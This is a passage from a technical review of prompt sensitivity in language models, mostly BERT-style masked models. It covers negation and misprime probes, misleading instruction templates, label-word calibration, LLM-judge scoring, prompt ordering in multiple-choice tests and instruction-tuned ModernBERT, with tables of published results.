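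Kassner and Schütze conclude that these models largely fail to learn what negation means. The overlap in predictions is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a negated template rarely has one correct answer and BERT learned to predict what people write. People usually deny things that someone might otherwise believe, so "was not born in" may well precede a plausible city. People also often write that some birds "cannot fly". The results do establish that a word's high probability in the blank doesn't mean BERT treats the completed sentence as true.

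Low overlap isn't evidence that a model handles negation, either. For dates of birth, BERT-large's top answers to the original and negated prompts overlapped in only 0.3% of cases, but people rarely write that someone was not born on a certain date, and the predictions were often nonsensical.

In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze controlled the training text by training BERT-base from scratch on artificial sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", using 200 invented subjects and ten pairs of opposites. For some subjects, they held out either the positive or the negated sentences for testing. The model completed about 90% of the training sentences correctly but only about 20% of the test sentences. It did equally badly on positive and negated test sentences, so the problem was a general failure to infer one sentence from the other. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true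 or false, it classified every test sentence correctly. Low scores on negated fill-in-the-blank sentences therefore don't show that the network can't learn negation.

### Misleading words before the question

A misprime is a wrong answer placed before the template, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]." Unlike a negation, it doesn't change which answer is correct. Kassner and Schütze added misprimes only to questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so any error is due to the added text. The table shows the percentage of these questions that BERT-large then got wrong.

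| Added text, for "Munich is located in [MASK]" | One answer per subject (7,034 facts) | Several answers per subject (2,774) | Birthplaces (386) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 22.1 | 26.6 | 11.7 |
| Answer to another question ("Somalia?") | 48.3 | 55.3 | 44.7 |
| BERT's own likely wrong answer ("Prussia?") | 59.9 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 41.2 | 43.9 | 98.4 |

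They conclude that BERT relies more on shallow pattern matching than on recalling facts. That conclusion is too strong for most of LAMA. About three quarters of the correct answers in the first two columns stayed correct when a random word was added, and about 40% did when the added word was a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly. Words tend to recur within a text, so training on text should teach a model to make a word more probable after it has appeared once. This tendency can lead BERT to a wrong answer even when it has stored the right one.

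For birthplaces, however, one plausible wrong city removed nearly all of BERT-large's correct answers, even with 20 sentences between it and the prompt. This fits the earlier evidence that BERT often guesses birthplaces from names, although a weakly stored fact would be just as easy to displace.

### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, applied the same idea to classification. They wrote more than 30 templates for textual inference, which is deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Some templates describe the task properly, while others describe a different task, insert an irrelevant sentence or add nothing. They argued that if a model uses the template as an instruction, it should perform best with the proper descriptions.

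Their main experiment on a masked model was few-shot. They trained ALBERT on 4 to 256 labelled RTE examples, each placed in a template with "yes" and "no" as the label words, and repeated the training with four different samples of examples. In the templates, P is the premise and H is the hypothesis. The scores are median accuracies.

| Kind of template | Example | 4 examples | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
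| Instructive | Given P Should we assume that "H" is true? | 58.3 | 67.0 | 70.2 | 78.3 |
| Moderately misleading | P Can that be paraphrased as: "H"? | 56.5 | 60.8 | 65.2 | 77.4 |
| Extremely misleading | P Is this a sports news? H | 58.8 | 63.9 | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| Irrelevant | P Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "H"? | 63.0 | 67.9 | 72.9 | 76.7 |
| Empty | P H | 55.6 | 57.2 | 63.2 | 73.3 |

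ALBERT learned about as quickly when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark about zoning as when it described the task. With 16 to 64 training examples, moderately misleading templates performed significantly worse than instructive ones, but extremely misleading templates did not. Webson and Pavlick take these results as a reason to doubt that models use instructions the way people do.

For ALBERT the evidence is weaker than that, because training on labelled examples can teach the task regardless of the template's wording. The irrelevant templates also kept a useful cue. They put the hypothesis in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark, which suits an answer of "yes" or "no". Removing this punctuation substantially lowered ALBERT's accuracy with irrelevant templates but made no significant difference with instructive ones. ALBERT was still sensitive to some changes in wording,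 since swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" in the best instructive prompt lowered its score by 22.2 points with 32 training examples.

Webson and Pavlick found that, with no labelled examples, all the models they tested except the T0 family, including GPT-3, scored only marginally above chance. They acknowledge that similar scores across templates are uninformative in that case, because a model that can't do the task will score near chance even if it understands the instruction.

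T0 generates text, so it is not a masked model in the sense used here. Its developers trained it on written instructions for dozens of datasets, none of them for textual inference. Averaging the zero-shot scores of the individual templates gives a clear pattern.

| Model | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion parameters | 65.7 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 60.5 |
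| T0, 11 billion | 75.7 | 71.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| T0++, 11 billion, trained on more datasets | 82.4 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 57.7 |

The smallest model has the most stable scores and the lowest accuracy with proper instructions. T0++ is the most accurate with proper instructions and loses the most accuracy when they are missing or wrong. Some of its low scores may come from following the template literally. Asked "Is this French?" about English text, a model that did so would always answer "no" and score 47.3% on the inference task, and T0++ scored 48.4%. But T0++ did not follow instructions reliably. When asked whether the text was grammatical, it scored 77.6%, while always answering "yes" would have given 52.7%.

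In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to such prompts, which had previously only been assumed. They gave each participant one test item and, for misleading instructions, used examples where the stated task and textual inference had opposite answers. People generally did the stated task. T0++ and a similar model, Flan-T5, tended to do textual inference anyway, while GPT-4 behaved more like people.

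When the instructions were irrelevant, though, people did textual inference anyway, as the models had. Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72%, as T0++ did, after reading a remark about Middle English inflections. In the later study, people given that remark scored 79%, although on deliberately easy examples. So doing well with an irrelevant template doesn't show that a model reads differently from a person. Ignoring a clear instruction to do a different task is better evidence that it does.

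### When stability is evidence of ability

A model's accuracy can stay the same across templates even when its answers change. For example, a model that guesses at random has about the same accuracy with every template, but its answers to individual questions keep changing. Measuring consistency exposes this kind of guessing, but a model that gives the same answer to every question is also consistent. Consistency also doesn't always rise with knowledge. Elazar and colleagues tested small RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text, and one trained on a million tokens was more consistent than one trained on a hundred million (37.1% against 31.5%), though about half as accurate (11.2% against 22.1%). The model trained on less text also had a smaller network, so the amount of text may not be the cause.

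Agreement across paraphrases is good evidence that a model has learned a fact if the answers are correct, giving the same answer to every question would score badly, and the answer changes when the subject or meaning of the question changes. Without the last condition, a model can score well on consistency even if part of the question has no effect on its answers. BERT meets that condition fairly well when the subject changes but poorly when the question is negated.

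Disagreement between paraphrases is harder to interpret. It rules out robust knowledge in the strict sense, but the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, or the wrong ones may have been failures to retrieve stored facts. For BERT, the gain from training on three unrelated relations suggests that at least some of the wrong answers were retrieval failures. A test with a single template can't reveal this disagreement because it produces only one answer per fact.

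## Label words and scoring: how much of the variation lies in the measurement

Two templates can also produce different answers because of the scoring rule, even if the input affects the model in the same way under both. The usual rule picks the more probable label word, and a word can be more probable simply because it fits the template well.

### How a template favours one answer in advance

*Beyond the Next Token* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from a left-to-right model. The test used a text unrelated to any of the classes, "knows grammar", and compared the label words "tree", "insect" and "grass". After "It is a", "tree" got 83% of the three words' combined probability. After "It is an", "insect" got 90%. The choice of "a" or "an" determined the answer because only "insect" begins with a vowel.

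A label word's prior is the probability the model assigns to it before the input's content has any effect. Calibration here means correcting for these priors, usually by dividing each label word's probability by its prior and choosing the class with the highest result.

The earlier example, in which the scorer recorded "The plot drags." as a positive review, illustrates this. Suppose the same template, "It was [MASK].", gives "good" 0.040 and "bad" 0.010 when the input is empty, and a second template gives the results in the lower half of the table. All the figures are invented.

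| | "good" | "bad" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First template, with the review | 0.020 | 0.015 | positive |
| First template, empty input | 0.040 | 0.010 | |
| First template, corrected | 0.50 | 1.50 | negative |
| Second template, with the review | 0.010 | 0.030 | negative |
| Second template, empty input | 0.015 | 0.015 | |
| Second template, corrected | 0.67 | 2.00 | negative |

Under the first template, the review halved the probability of "good" and raised that of "bad" by half. These changes were in the right direction but too small to overcome the template's bias toward "good". When the probabilities are divided by the priors, "good" is chosen only if the model gave it more than four times the probability of "bad". The second template has no such bias, so the correction doesn't change its answer. The correction therefore makes the two templates agree without any change to the model.

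The result depends on the estimate of the priors. If the researcher had used "N/A" as the meaningless input and the first template had given 0.024 and 0.020, the corrected scores would be 0.83 and 0.75, and the answer would be positive again. The researcher could instead average each label word's probability over a batch of real, unlabelled reviews. This avoids feeding the model strange text, but if most of the reviews are favourable, "good" should have a higher average, and dividing by that average would wrongly lower its score.

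### When synonyms split the probability

A correct label word can also score below a wrong one because other words express the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Surface Form Competition* with a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not among the options. Probabilities sum to one, so the probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", and a wrong option such as "puddle" can score higher.

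Their remedy is to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "? the answer is:", which is the same as dividing by a prior. In tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, this method had the best or joint best score on more than 60% of the datasets for every size.

It is less clear that competition between synonyms explains the improvement. To remove the competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed questions about causes and effects. Instead of comparing the probabilities of two explanations after "The bar closed because", they compared how probable each explanation made "the bar closed". Only one string is scored, so it doesn't compete with others. They conclude that competition was the main reason ordinary scoring did poorly. But reversing the questions raised the average score over the eight models only from 71.9% to 72.7%,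 while dividing by the prior raised it to 74.8%. They suggest that the reversed questions are less natural, which may explain the small gain. Or division may mostly correct for some answers being more common than others.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, separate the two problems more carefully. The ideal scorer would add up the probabilities of every expression with the same meaning as an option, but this is rarely possible because nobody has a complete list of those expressions. They show that competition can't change the answer when the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the dragging-plot example, 96.5% of the probability lies outside the label words and the gap is half a percentage point, so competition could easily have changed the answer.

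Dividing by a fixed prior would not fully solve this, because it corrects only for the probability that synonyms usually take from "bad". "Slow" takes much more when the review is about a dragging plot than when it is about bad acting. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the correction generally reduced accuracy for models that did better when the prompt listed the options.

Holtzman and colleagues' correction also did not generally make scores less sensitive to templates. With 15 templates for SST-2, it raised the average accuracy of all eight models, but the standard deviation across templates fell only for the largest. For the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 69.8% and the standard deviation from 8.2 to 13.3 points. Many of the uncorrected scores were probably close to 50%, which kept their spread small. The correction seems to have helped some templates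 much more than others.

### Reweighting the label words

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, had more success in reducing the spread. They multiply each label word's probability by a weight α before choosing,

predicted class = argmax over c of α(c) · p(v(c) | t(x))

and compare three ways of setting the weights. The simplest divides by the probability after an empty input, so α(c) = 1 / p(v(c) | t(∅)). "Prior matching" instead uses a set of unlabelled inputs and searches for weights that make the average predicted probability of each class equal to its true share of the data. Since the true shares are normally unknown, they assume that all classes are equally common. As an upper limit, they also find the weights that give the highest accuracy on the labelled test data.

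The model was FlanT5-large, a text generator trained to follow instructions on 1,836 tasks. For each two-class task, Liusie and colleagues combined six templates with 25 pairs of label words, and for inference they used 64 triples. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation over all these prompts.

| Task | Uncorrected | Empty input | Prior matching | Best weights, using labels |
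|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment) | 85.4 ± 12.7 | 92.1 ± 3.2 | 93.1 ± 3.3 | 93.5 ± 2.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 78.8 ± 14.0 | 89.1 ± 3.8 | 90.9 ± 1.6 | 91.2 ± 1.5 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 86.0 ± 13.8 | 95.0 ± 1.8 | 96.0 ± 0.8 | 96.1 ± 0.7 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 65.4 ± 14.0 | 77.4 ± 6.6 | 79.1 ± 2.4 | 82.3 ± 2.8 |
| SNLI (inference) | 45.2 ± 13.7 | 75.2 ± 10.4 | 78.5 ± 9.3 | 79.4 ± 8.2 |
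| MNLI (inference) | 43.5 ± 11.3 | 66.1 ± 9.7 | 69.8 ± 9.7 | 70.8 ± 8.6 |

Prior matching removed 74% to 94% of the standard deviation on sentiment and 83% on paraphrases, but only 32% on SNLI and 14% on MNLI. The last column shows that better weights would hardly have helped on these two inference datasets. Even weights chosen with the test labels left a standard deviation of more than 8 points, so most of the remaining variation there can't come from a constant preference for certain label words.

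The uncorrected spread is larger than a user who chose label words sensibly would see. The 25 pairs combine each of five positive words with each of five negative words, so "fantastic" is sometimes paired with "bad", a much more common word. With so many mismatched pairs, reweighting is bound to look effective. In van de Kar and colleagues' experiment, where the words in each pair were about equally strong, accuracy varied by only five points.

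The assumption of equal classes also fits benchmarks better than real data. If 90% of a shop's reviews were positive, prior matching would lower the weight of the positive word until the two classes had the same average probability, turning some correct answers into errors. Liusie and colleagues' method can use the true class proportions if they are known, but estimating them usually requires labeled examples.

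Correction also can't give a model an ability it lacks. On SNLI, the smaller FlanT5-base averaged 37.4% uncorrected and 44.7% with prior matching, and the standard deviation stayed at about 6 points. On sentiment, which it already classified fairly well, its spread fell about as sharply as the larger model's. With Llama-2-chat, dividing by the empty-input priors also narrowed the spread on sentiment, though less.

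### Calibration on masked models

None of those models is a masked language model. *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) reports a comparable test on RoBERTa-large, which is one. The test used four handwritten templates per dataset, with the class name as the label word, and estimated the priors by averaging over 200 unlabelled texts. The table shows the average score over the four templates, with its standard deviation, and the score of the best template.

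| Dataset | Classes | Uncorrected | Best template | Corrected | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75.1 ± 6.2 | 79.0 | 79.9 ± 0.7 | 81.0 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 66.6 ± 2.3 | 68.4 | 73.9 ± 4.9 | 82.6 |
| Yahoo | 10 | 45.4 ± 7.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 ± 1.4 | 58.8 |
| Amazon | 2 | 80.2 ± 8.8 | 87.8 | 91.4 ± 1.6 | 93.5 |
| IMDb | 2 | 86.4 ± 4.0 | 92.0 | 91.6 ± 3.0 | 93.7 |

(Hu and colleagues call the ± figures standard errors. But the best uncorrected template on AG News is only 3.9 points above the mean of the four, which makes a standard error of 6.2 impossible, so these must be standard deviations.)

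On four of the five datasets, the average template with correction beats the best template without it, and achieving that average requires no labeled examples. Much of the apparent difference in template quality was a difference in the templates' priors. Correction narrowed the spread between templates except on DBPedia, where all the uncorrected templates did about equally badly and correction helped one far more than the rest.

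He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, tested RoBERTa-large on eight datasets. Dividing each label word's probability by its probability for a short neutral text raised the average zero-shot score from 44.3 to 51.1. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 64.0% on Subj, where Gao and colleagues' zero-shot score had also been near chance. Label-word priors apparently explain part of these near-chance results, though the corrected score was still far below the same model's score after fine-tuning on a few examples.

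On DBPedia, however, the same correction lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 54.1%, while Hu and colleagues' version raised it by about seven points. The prompts and the methods of estimating the priors both differed, and He and colleagues found that their scores varied with the choice of neutral text.

They propose adjusting the model instead of its output. They had GPT-4 write about a thousand meaningless inputs, such as "A message without purpose.", and kept the 80% that fitted best with the template. They then changed RoBERTa's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its results, to make the label words equally probable after these inputs. The bias terms make up about 0.1% of the model's parameters. The average score rose to 54.0, but they used accuracy on the labelled test sets to decide when to stop adjusting, so this isn't strictly a zero-shot result. The new score also comes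 from a slightly different model from the one that scored 44.3.

A study of Italian models shows how priors can affect a comparison. *Prompting Encoder Models for Zero-Shot Classification* (Auriemma, Miliani and colleagues, 2024) compared UmBERTo, a general masked model, with BureauBERTo, a version further trained on administrative, banking and insurance documents. One task was to label names in administrative texts with one of six types, such as person, law or public office. The study used one template for this task, with three sets of label words. The scores are F1, averaged over the six types.

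| Label words | BureauBERTo: none | Empty input | Batch | UmBERTo: none | Empty input | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Chosen by hand | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Generated by the model | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Without calibration, UmBERTo is well ahead with the class names, but BureauBERTo is well ahead with the handpicked words. After calibration on a batch of real sentences, UmBERTo leads by one to three points with every set of label words. BureauBERTo's scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.52 before calibration and from 0.55 to 0.60 after it. The advantage that specialised training appeared to give when the handpicked words were used came largely from how well those words suited each model.

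The choice of label words can make a model seem unable to recognise people's names when it can. UmBERTo's F1 on persons was 0.83 with the single label word "persona". Adding the Italian words for "particulars" and "name" lowered it to 0.00, because the model then labelled almost every person as an organisation. With batch calibration and the same three words, the F1 was 0.80.

Calibration did not always help. For court judgments, correcting with an empty input lowered UmBERTo's score with the generated label words from 0.19 to 0.11. In a task that sorted administrative documents into thirteen topics, BureauBERTo's scores still ranged from 0.31 to 0.42 after batch calibration, depending on the label words. Auriemma and colleagues also drew their batches so that every class was represented in a planned proportion, which requires labeled data. Someone without labels might get worse estimates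 of the priors.

### Judging written answers instead of probabilities

For models that write text, a researcher can avoid label words altogether by letting the model answer freely and having another model judge whether the answer is correct. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared this with conventional scoring on seven instruction-trained models, using 12 templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, conventional scoring picks the option with the highest probability. The accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model, then ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005, around a mean of 0.90. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least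 0.03.)

Rankings also became more stable, with the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a conventional scorer that recognises equivalent formulas was about as stable as the judge. The problem is therefore overly rigid scoring, and using a judge is only one way to fix it.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their conclusion is convincing for average scores on ARC-Challenge, but individual answers changed more than the averages suggest. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA, a harder science test, only 52% of the questions were right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Using a judge also changes the task, because the model has to write an answer instead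 of assigning a probability to "B".

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, locate some of the variation inside the network. They gave left-to-right models of up to 4 billion parameters the same questions in 12 templates. Templates with the same meaning started out with similar internal representations, which grew further apart from layer to layer. Forcing the representations to match at one layer made the models less sensitive to wording. The template usually affected the models' raw output scores more than the question did.

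These findings are compatible with Hua and colleagues' results. A template can change the scores considerably without changing which answer the model would write, and raising every score equally doesn't change the probabilities. Liu and Chu also studied next-token probabilities, the measure on which Gemma-2 looked so unstable.

Having a judge grade written answers doesn't work for BERT, which only fills in a blank. Its most probable word may be "over" or "long", which doesn't indicate either class. Having a judge count "boring" as negative would just add it to the label words. So the nearest equivalent is to decide beforehand which words in the vocabulary support each class, and then combine the probabilities of each class's words.

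Hu and colleagues expanded each class name into a long list of related words from public word lists, so that "physics" could count towards science. Without adjustment, the lists lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News from 75.1% with one word per class to 55.5%. Dividing each word's probability by its prior raised accuracy to 81.4%, and removing rare and poorly matched words raised it to 84.8%. A lenient scorer that accepts many words per class therefore depends on calibration when used with a masked model, because a longer list brings in more words with unequal priors. The lists also reflect their compilers' opinions, which are sometimes odd, such as including "Aristotle" under politics.

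### Scoring several positions at once

Qian and colleagues tried to make left-to-right models less dependent on the first word after the prompt, which is often "a", "so" or "very", with the informative word coming later. Their method appends meaningless placeholder tokens to the prompt and reads the model's predictions at every position in a single run. Each placeholder stands for a word not yet generated, so the predictions approximate an average over many possible continuations.

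One study tested two Llama 2 models on seven classification datasets, with more than 30 prompts for each. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it compared the label words' probabilities at one later position, which depended on the length of the input. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it took a vote across a range of positions and calibrated the result.

| Model | Measure | Next word only | Calibrated (three versions) | Several positions |
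|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Average accuracy | 56.5 | 58.5–62.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Standard deviation | 10.2 | 9.0–14.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Average accuracy | 53.3 | 54.7–56.3 | 67.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Standard deviation | 9.0 | 9.1–9.5 | 6.0 |

The spread almost disappeared for the smaller model. For the larger one, it fell by only a third, and it grew by 38% on two of the three sentiment datasets. Calibration with meaningless text raised average accuracy a little but hardly narrowed the spread, in contrast to the results for FlanT5 and RoBERTa.

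The improvement for the 13-billion-parameter model may come partly from reading its predictions far from the prompt, where the wording has little influence. Qian and colleagues found that the method works about as well with no prompt. Reading predictions farther from the prompt makes the score more reproducible, but it doesn't mean that the model has learned to treat different wordings alike. On DBPedia, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 9.7 to 0.5 points while average accuracy stayed at 64%, so the better prompts must have lost accuracy.

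They did not test masked models. BERT could do something similar without placeholders, since its training already hides several words at a time and it predicts all of them in one run. A template such as "It was [MASK] [MASK]." would leave room for "very" before "boring", but it is an open question whether this would make BERT less sensitive to the template.

### How much variation remains

For masked models, Hu and colleagues' corrected scores give the most direct estimate of how much results still vary with the template, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 4.9 points. On Amazon reviews, two templates picked at random would typically have differed by about 12 points before correction and about 2 after it. Four templates are too few to estimate a spread precisely, and all four were sensible sentences about topics or sentiment. If masked models resemble FlanT5, much more of the variation would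 remain after correction on inference tasks.

The remaining variation is harder to correct because it depends on the input. A weight for each label word can cancel a template's constant bias toward "good", but it can't help if a comment about a dragging plot lowers the probability of "good" under one template and doesn't change it under another.

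## Multiple-choice questions: encoders at chance level and after instruction tuning

A multiple-choice prompt contains a question, a list of lettered options and often a passage, so it has more parts to arrange than a sentence with a blank. The letters serve as label words. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) changed the order of the parts while keeping the parts themselves nearly the same.

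Twenty-one left-to-right models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters averaged 69.3% accuracy on four reading tests when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, a loss of 14.7 points. The tests, all with four options per question, were LogiQA (logic problems from a Chinese civil service exam), SciQ (science questions), and RACE-M and RACE-H (questions from English exams in Chinese middle and high schools).

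Ok and Lee considered three explanations, and their results count against the first two. The first was that training text usually puts the passage first. Models with and without instruction training lost about the same amount (14.1 and 14.7 points), and five solved examples with the passage last recovered only 3.1 points. The second was that models lose information about the options while processing a long passage. When prompted to repeat the options, models were slightly more accurate with the passage last (94.7% against 93.5%).

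They settled on the third explanation, which is that a left-to-right model computes each token's internal vector only from that token and the ones before it. If the options come first, the model encodes them without seeing the passage, and only the tokens after the options can draw on both. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, as this explanation predicts.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They put the passage first but blocked the models from using it when processing the options, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is 12 points lower than with the passage last, when the models also process the options without the passage, so the blocking probably disrupted the models in other ways too. On SciQ, the blocking lowered one Qwen model's accuracy from 98% to 25%, although it scored 93% with the passage last.

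In a masked model, every token's vector can depend on the whole text, so the order should matter less. Ok and Lee tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They call these models encoders, a common name for networks that use context from both sides to turn text into vectors. The average difference between the two orders was only 0.02 points, which they present as strong evidence for their explanation.

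### No gap at chance level

The masked models' accuracy, reported in the appendix, undermines that evidence. The six models averaged between 20.9% and 23.8%, whichever order the prompt used. Random guessing would score 25%, so because of this floor effect, the test couldn't show whether moving the passage hurt their performance.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest. With four options, its accuracy is

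accuracy = s + (1 − s)/4

By this formula, the left-to-right models solved about 59% of the questions with the passage first and 39% with it last, so they lost a third of the questions they could solve. A model with 28% accuracy solves only 4%. If it also lost a third, its accuracy would fall by one percentage point.

Ok and Lee's own left-to-right models show the same thing. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 14.6 points on SciQ and 18.3 on RACE-M when the passage moved to the end. On LogiQA, where it had scored only 28.7%, it gained half a point. That gain is not evidence that this left-to-right model processes LogiQA passages in both directions.

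The masked models don't seem to have guessed at random either. Four of the six scored between 16% and 18% on RACE-H in both orders. That test has 3,498 questions, so random guessing would rarely give a score more than about 1.5 points from 25%. The two ALBERT models also scored within a point of each other on every test, despite their different sizes. A likely explanation is that the models nearly always chose the same letter, which is seldom correct on RACE-H. A model that always did this would have a gap of exactly zero.

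The scoring rule may have encouraged this. The prompt ended with "Among A, B, C, D, the answer is [MASK].", and each option's score was the higher of the scores for its capital and lower-case letter. Since "a" is a far more common word than "b", "c" or "d", and Ok and Lee did not correct for label-word priors, option A may have started with a large advantage. They did not report how often each model chose each letter, so this is a guess.

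BERT's training text of books and Wikipedia articles also contains few lists of lettered options followed by the letter of the right one. To answer correctly, BERT has to understand the passage, pick an option and give its letter. Failing at the last step alone is enough to produce a score near chance. The RACE-H passages average about 350 words, so some prompts may also have come close to or exceeded the 512-token limit of most older masked models. The scores are therefore very weak evidence of how well these models understand what they read.

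Ok and Lee apply this reasoning to five small Mamba models, which process text from left to right by a different mechanism. These models averaged 24.4% with the passage first and 23.4% with it last. Ok and Lee call these results uninformative because they are near chance, and note that they match the pattern of the masked models. If near-chance accuracy makes the small gap uninformative for Mamba, it does so for BERT too.

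### Better evidence from Flan-T5 and Dream

Two other kinds of model in the paper can use context from both sides and score well above chance. Flan-T5 has one network that reads the whole prompt in both directions and another that writes the answer. Dream is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masks. The table pairs each with a left-to-right model from the same experiments, chosen for comparable accuracy or, for Dream, a shared origin. The figures are averages over the four tests.

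| Model | Reads in both directions | Passage first | Passage last | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | yes | 52.7 | 49.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | no | 55.5 | 44.9 | 10.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | yes | 77.4 | 76.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 77.0 | 64.9 | 12.1 |
| Dream-7B, base | yes | 77.6 | 78.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 81.9 | 65.5 | 16.4 |

These results support Ok and Lee's explanation. At similar accuracy, the left-to-right models lose several times as much accuracy as Flan-T5 when the passage moves. The comparison with Dream is the most convincing, because its developers retrained Qwen2.5-7B to fill in masks, and the retrained model no longer loses accuracy when the passage moves. It still uses the passage, since its accuracy drops to 61.6% without one.

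The retraining changed more than the direction of attention, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But the explanation predicts a drop for any model that processes text strictly from left to right, and two larger Mamba models, which score above 70% with the passage first, lose about 18 points when it comes later.

So Ok and Lee are probably right about left-to-right models, but their BERT results don't support this, nor do they show that masked models are unaffected by order. Flan-T5-small still lost 7.1 points on RACE-M, so a network can read in both directions and remain somewhat sensitive to where the passage is. Finding out whether this is true of masked models would require testing one that can do the task.

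### Diffusion models and the number of masks

Diffusion models such as Dream and LLaDA are the closest large relatives of BERT. Their training hides anywhere from almost none to all of the tokens, whereas BERT's selects a fixed 15%. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of masks after the prompt and fills them in over several rounds, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes. Someone has to choose the number of masks, which affects accuracy even when the answer is a single token. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) gave the models multiple-choice questions, such as which of three words is an adjective, with solved examples in the prompt, and scored only the first mask. Adding extra masks after that one lowered accuracy by up to 23 percentage points for the base version of LLaDA and 27 for the instruction-trained version.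 Adding dots instead lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points. Dream lost only 6 and 8 points with about 20 extra masks.

Piskorz and colleagues suggest that masks affect Dream less than LLaDA because Dream began as a left-to-right model, while LLaDA was trained from scratch on masked text. LLaDA recovered most of the lost accuracy when it filled in the extra masks over 40 steps instead of all at once. Further training to give the same answer regardless of the number of masks also helped. The lower scores therefore don't mean that LLaDA was unable to do the task. Piskorz and colleagues recommend that benchmark reports include the number of masks used.

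The same problem arises with longer answers. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui (2026), in *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models*, found that predicted answer length varies widely even within one dataset, which makes performance sensitive to the length someone chooses. This has rarely come up with BERT, which usually fills one blank, but it would matter for any template that used several masks to fit a longer answer.

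### Teaching a masked model the format

Masked models can do well on lettered multiple-choice questions after instruction tuning. Clavié and colleagues further trained ModernBERT-Large, a masked model with 395 million parameters, on instructions and answers to produce ModernBERT-Large-Instruct. It scored 43.1% on MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in 57 subjects. That is better than SmolLM2-360M, a left-to-right model of similar size (35.8%), and close to Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters (45.8%).

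The training data came from FLAN, a collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. About 120 million of its 396 million examples have an answer that fits in one token. Clavié and colleagues limited how many came from the largest datasets, removed MMLU and some other test data, and kept 20 million examples. In each one, they put a single [MASK] where the answer belonged and a marker token before it to signal the answer. The model then learned to predict the hidden answer the same way it had learned to predict hidden words, so it needed no new classification head.

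The researchers worried that the model would forget its general language skills if they trained it only on short answers, so they planned to use ordinary masked text for a fifth of the examples. A bug made [MASK] itself the correct answer for every hidden token in these examples, so the model could learn almost nothing from them. Surprisingly, the model trained with this bug performed better than the other versions.

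| Training examples | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 37.1 | 13.2 |
| 80% answers, 20% ordinary masked text | 41.8 | 14.7 |
| 80% answers, 20% with the bug | 43.1 | 17.2 |

(MMLU-Pro is a harder test with ten options per question, so chance level is about 10%.)

Clavié and colleagues found the same ordering with several random seeds. They suggest that the useless examples acted as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting the training answers too closely. They seem to have chosen the final version by these same scores, so the 43.1% result is not quite zero-shot. The advantage is probably small, since there were only three versions to choose from.

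The gains did not extend to every task. When sorting texts into three reading levels, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct scored 20.6, while an older zero-shot method based on RoBERTa scored 40.7.

### Comparing encoders after the same training

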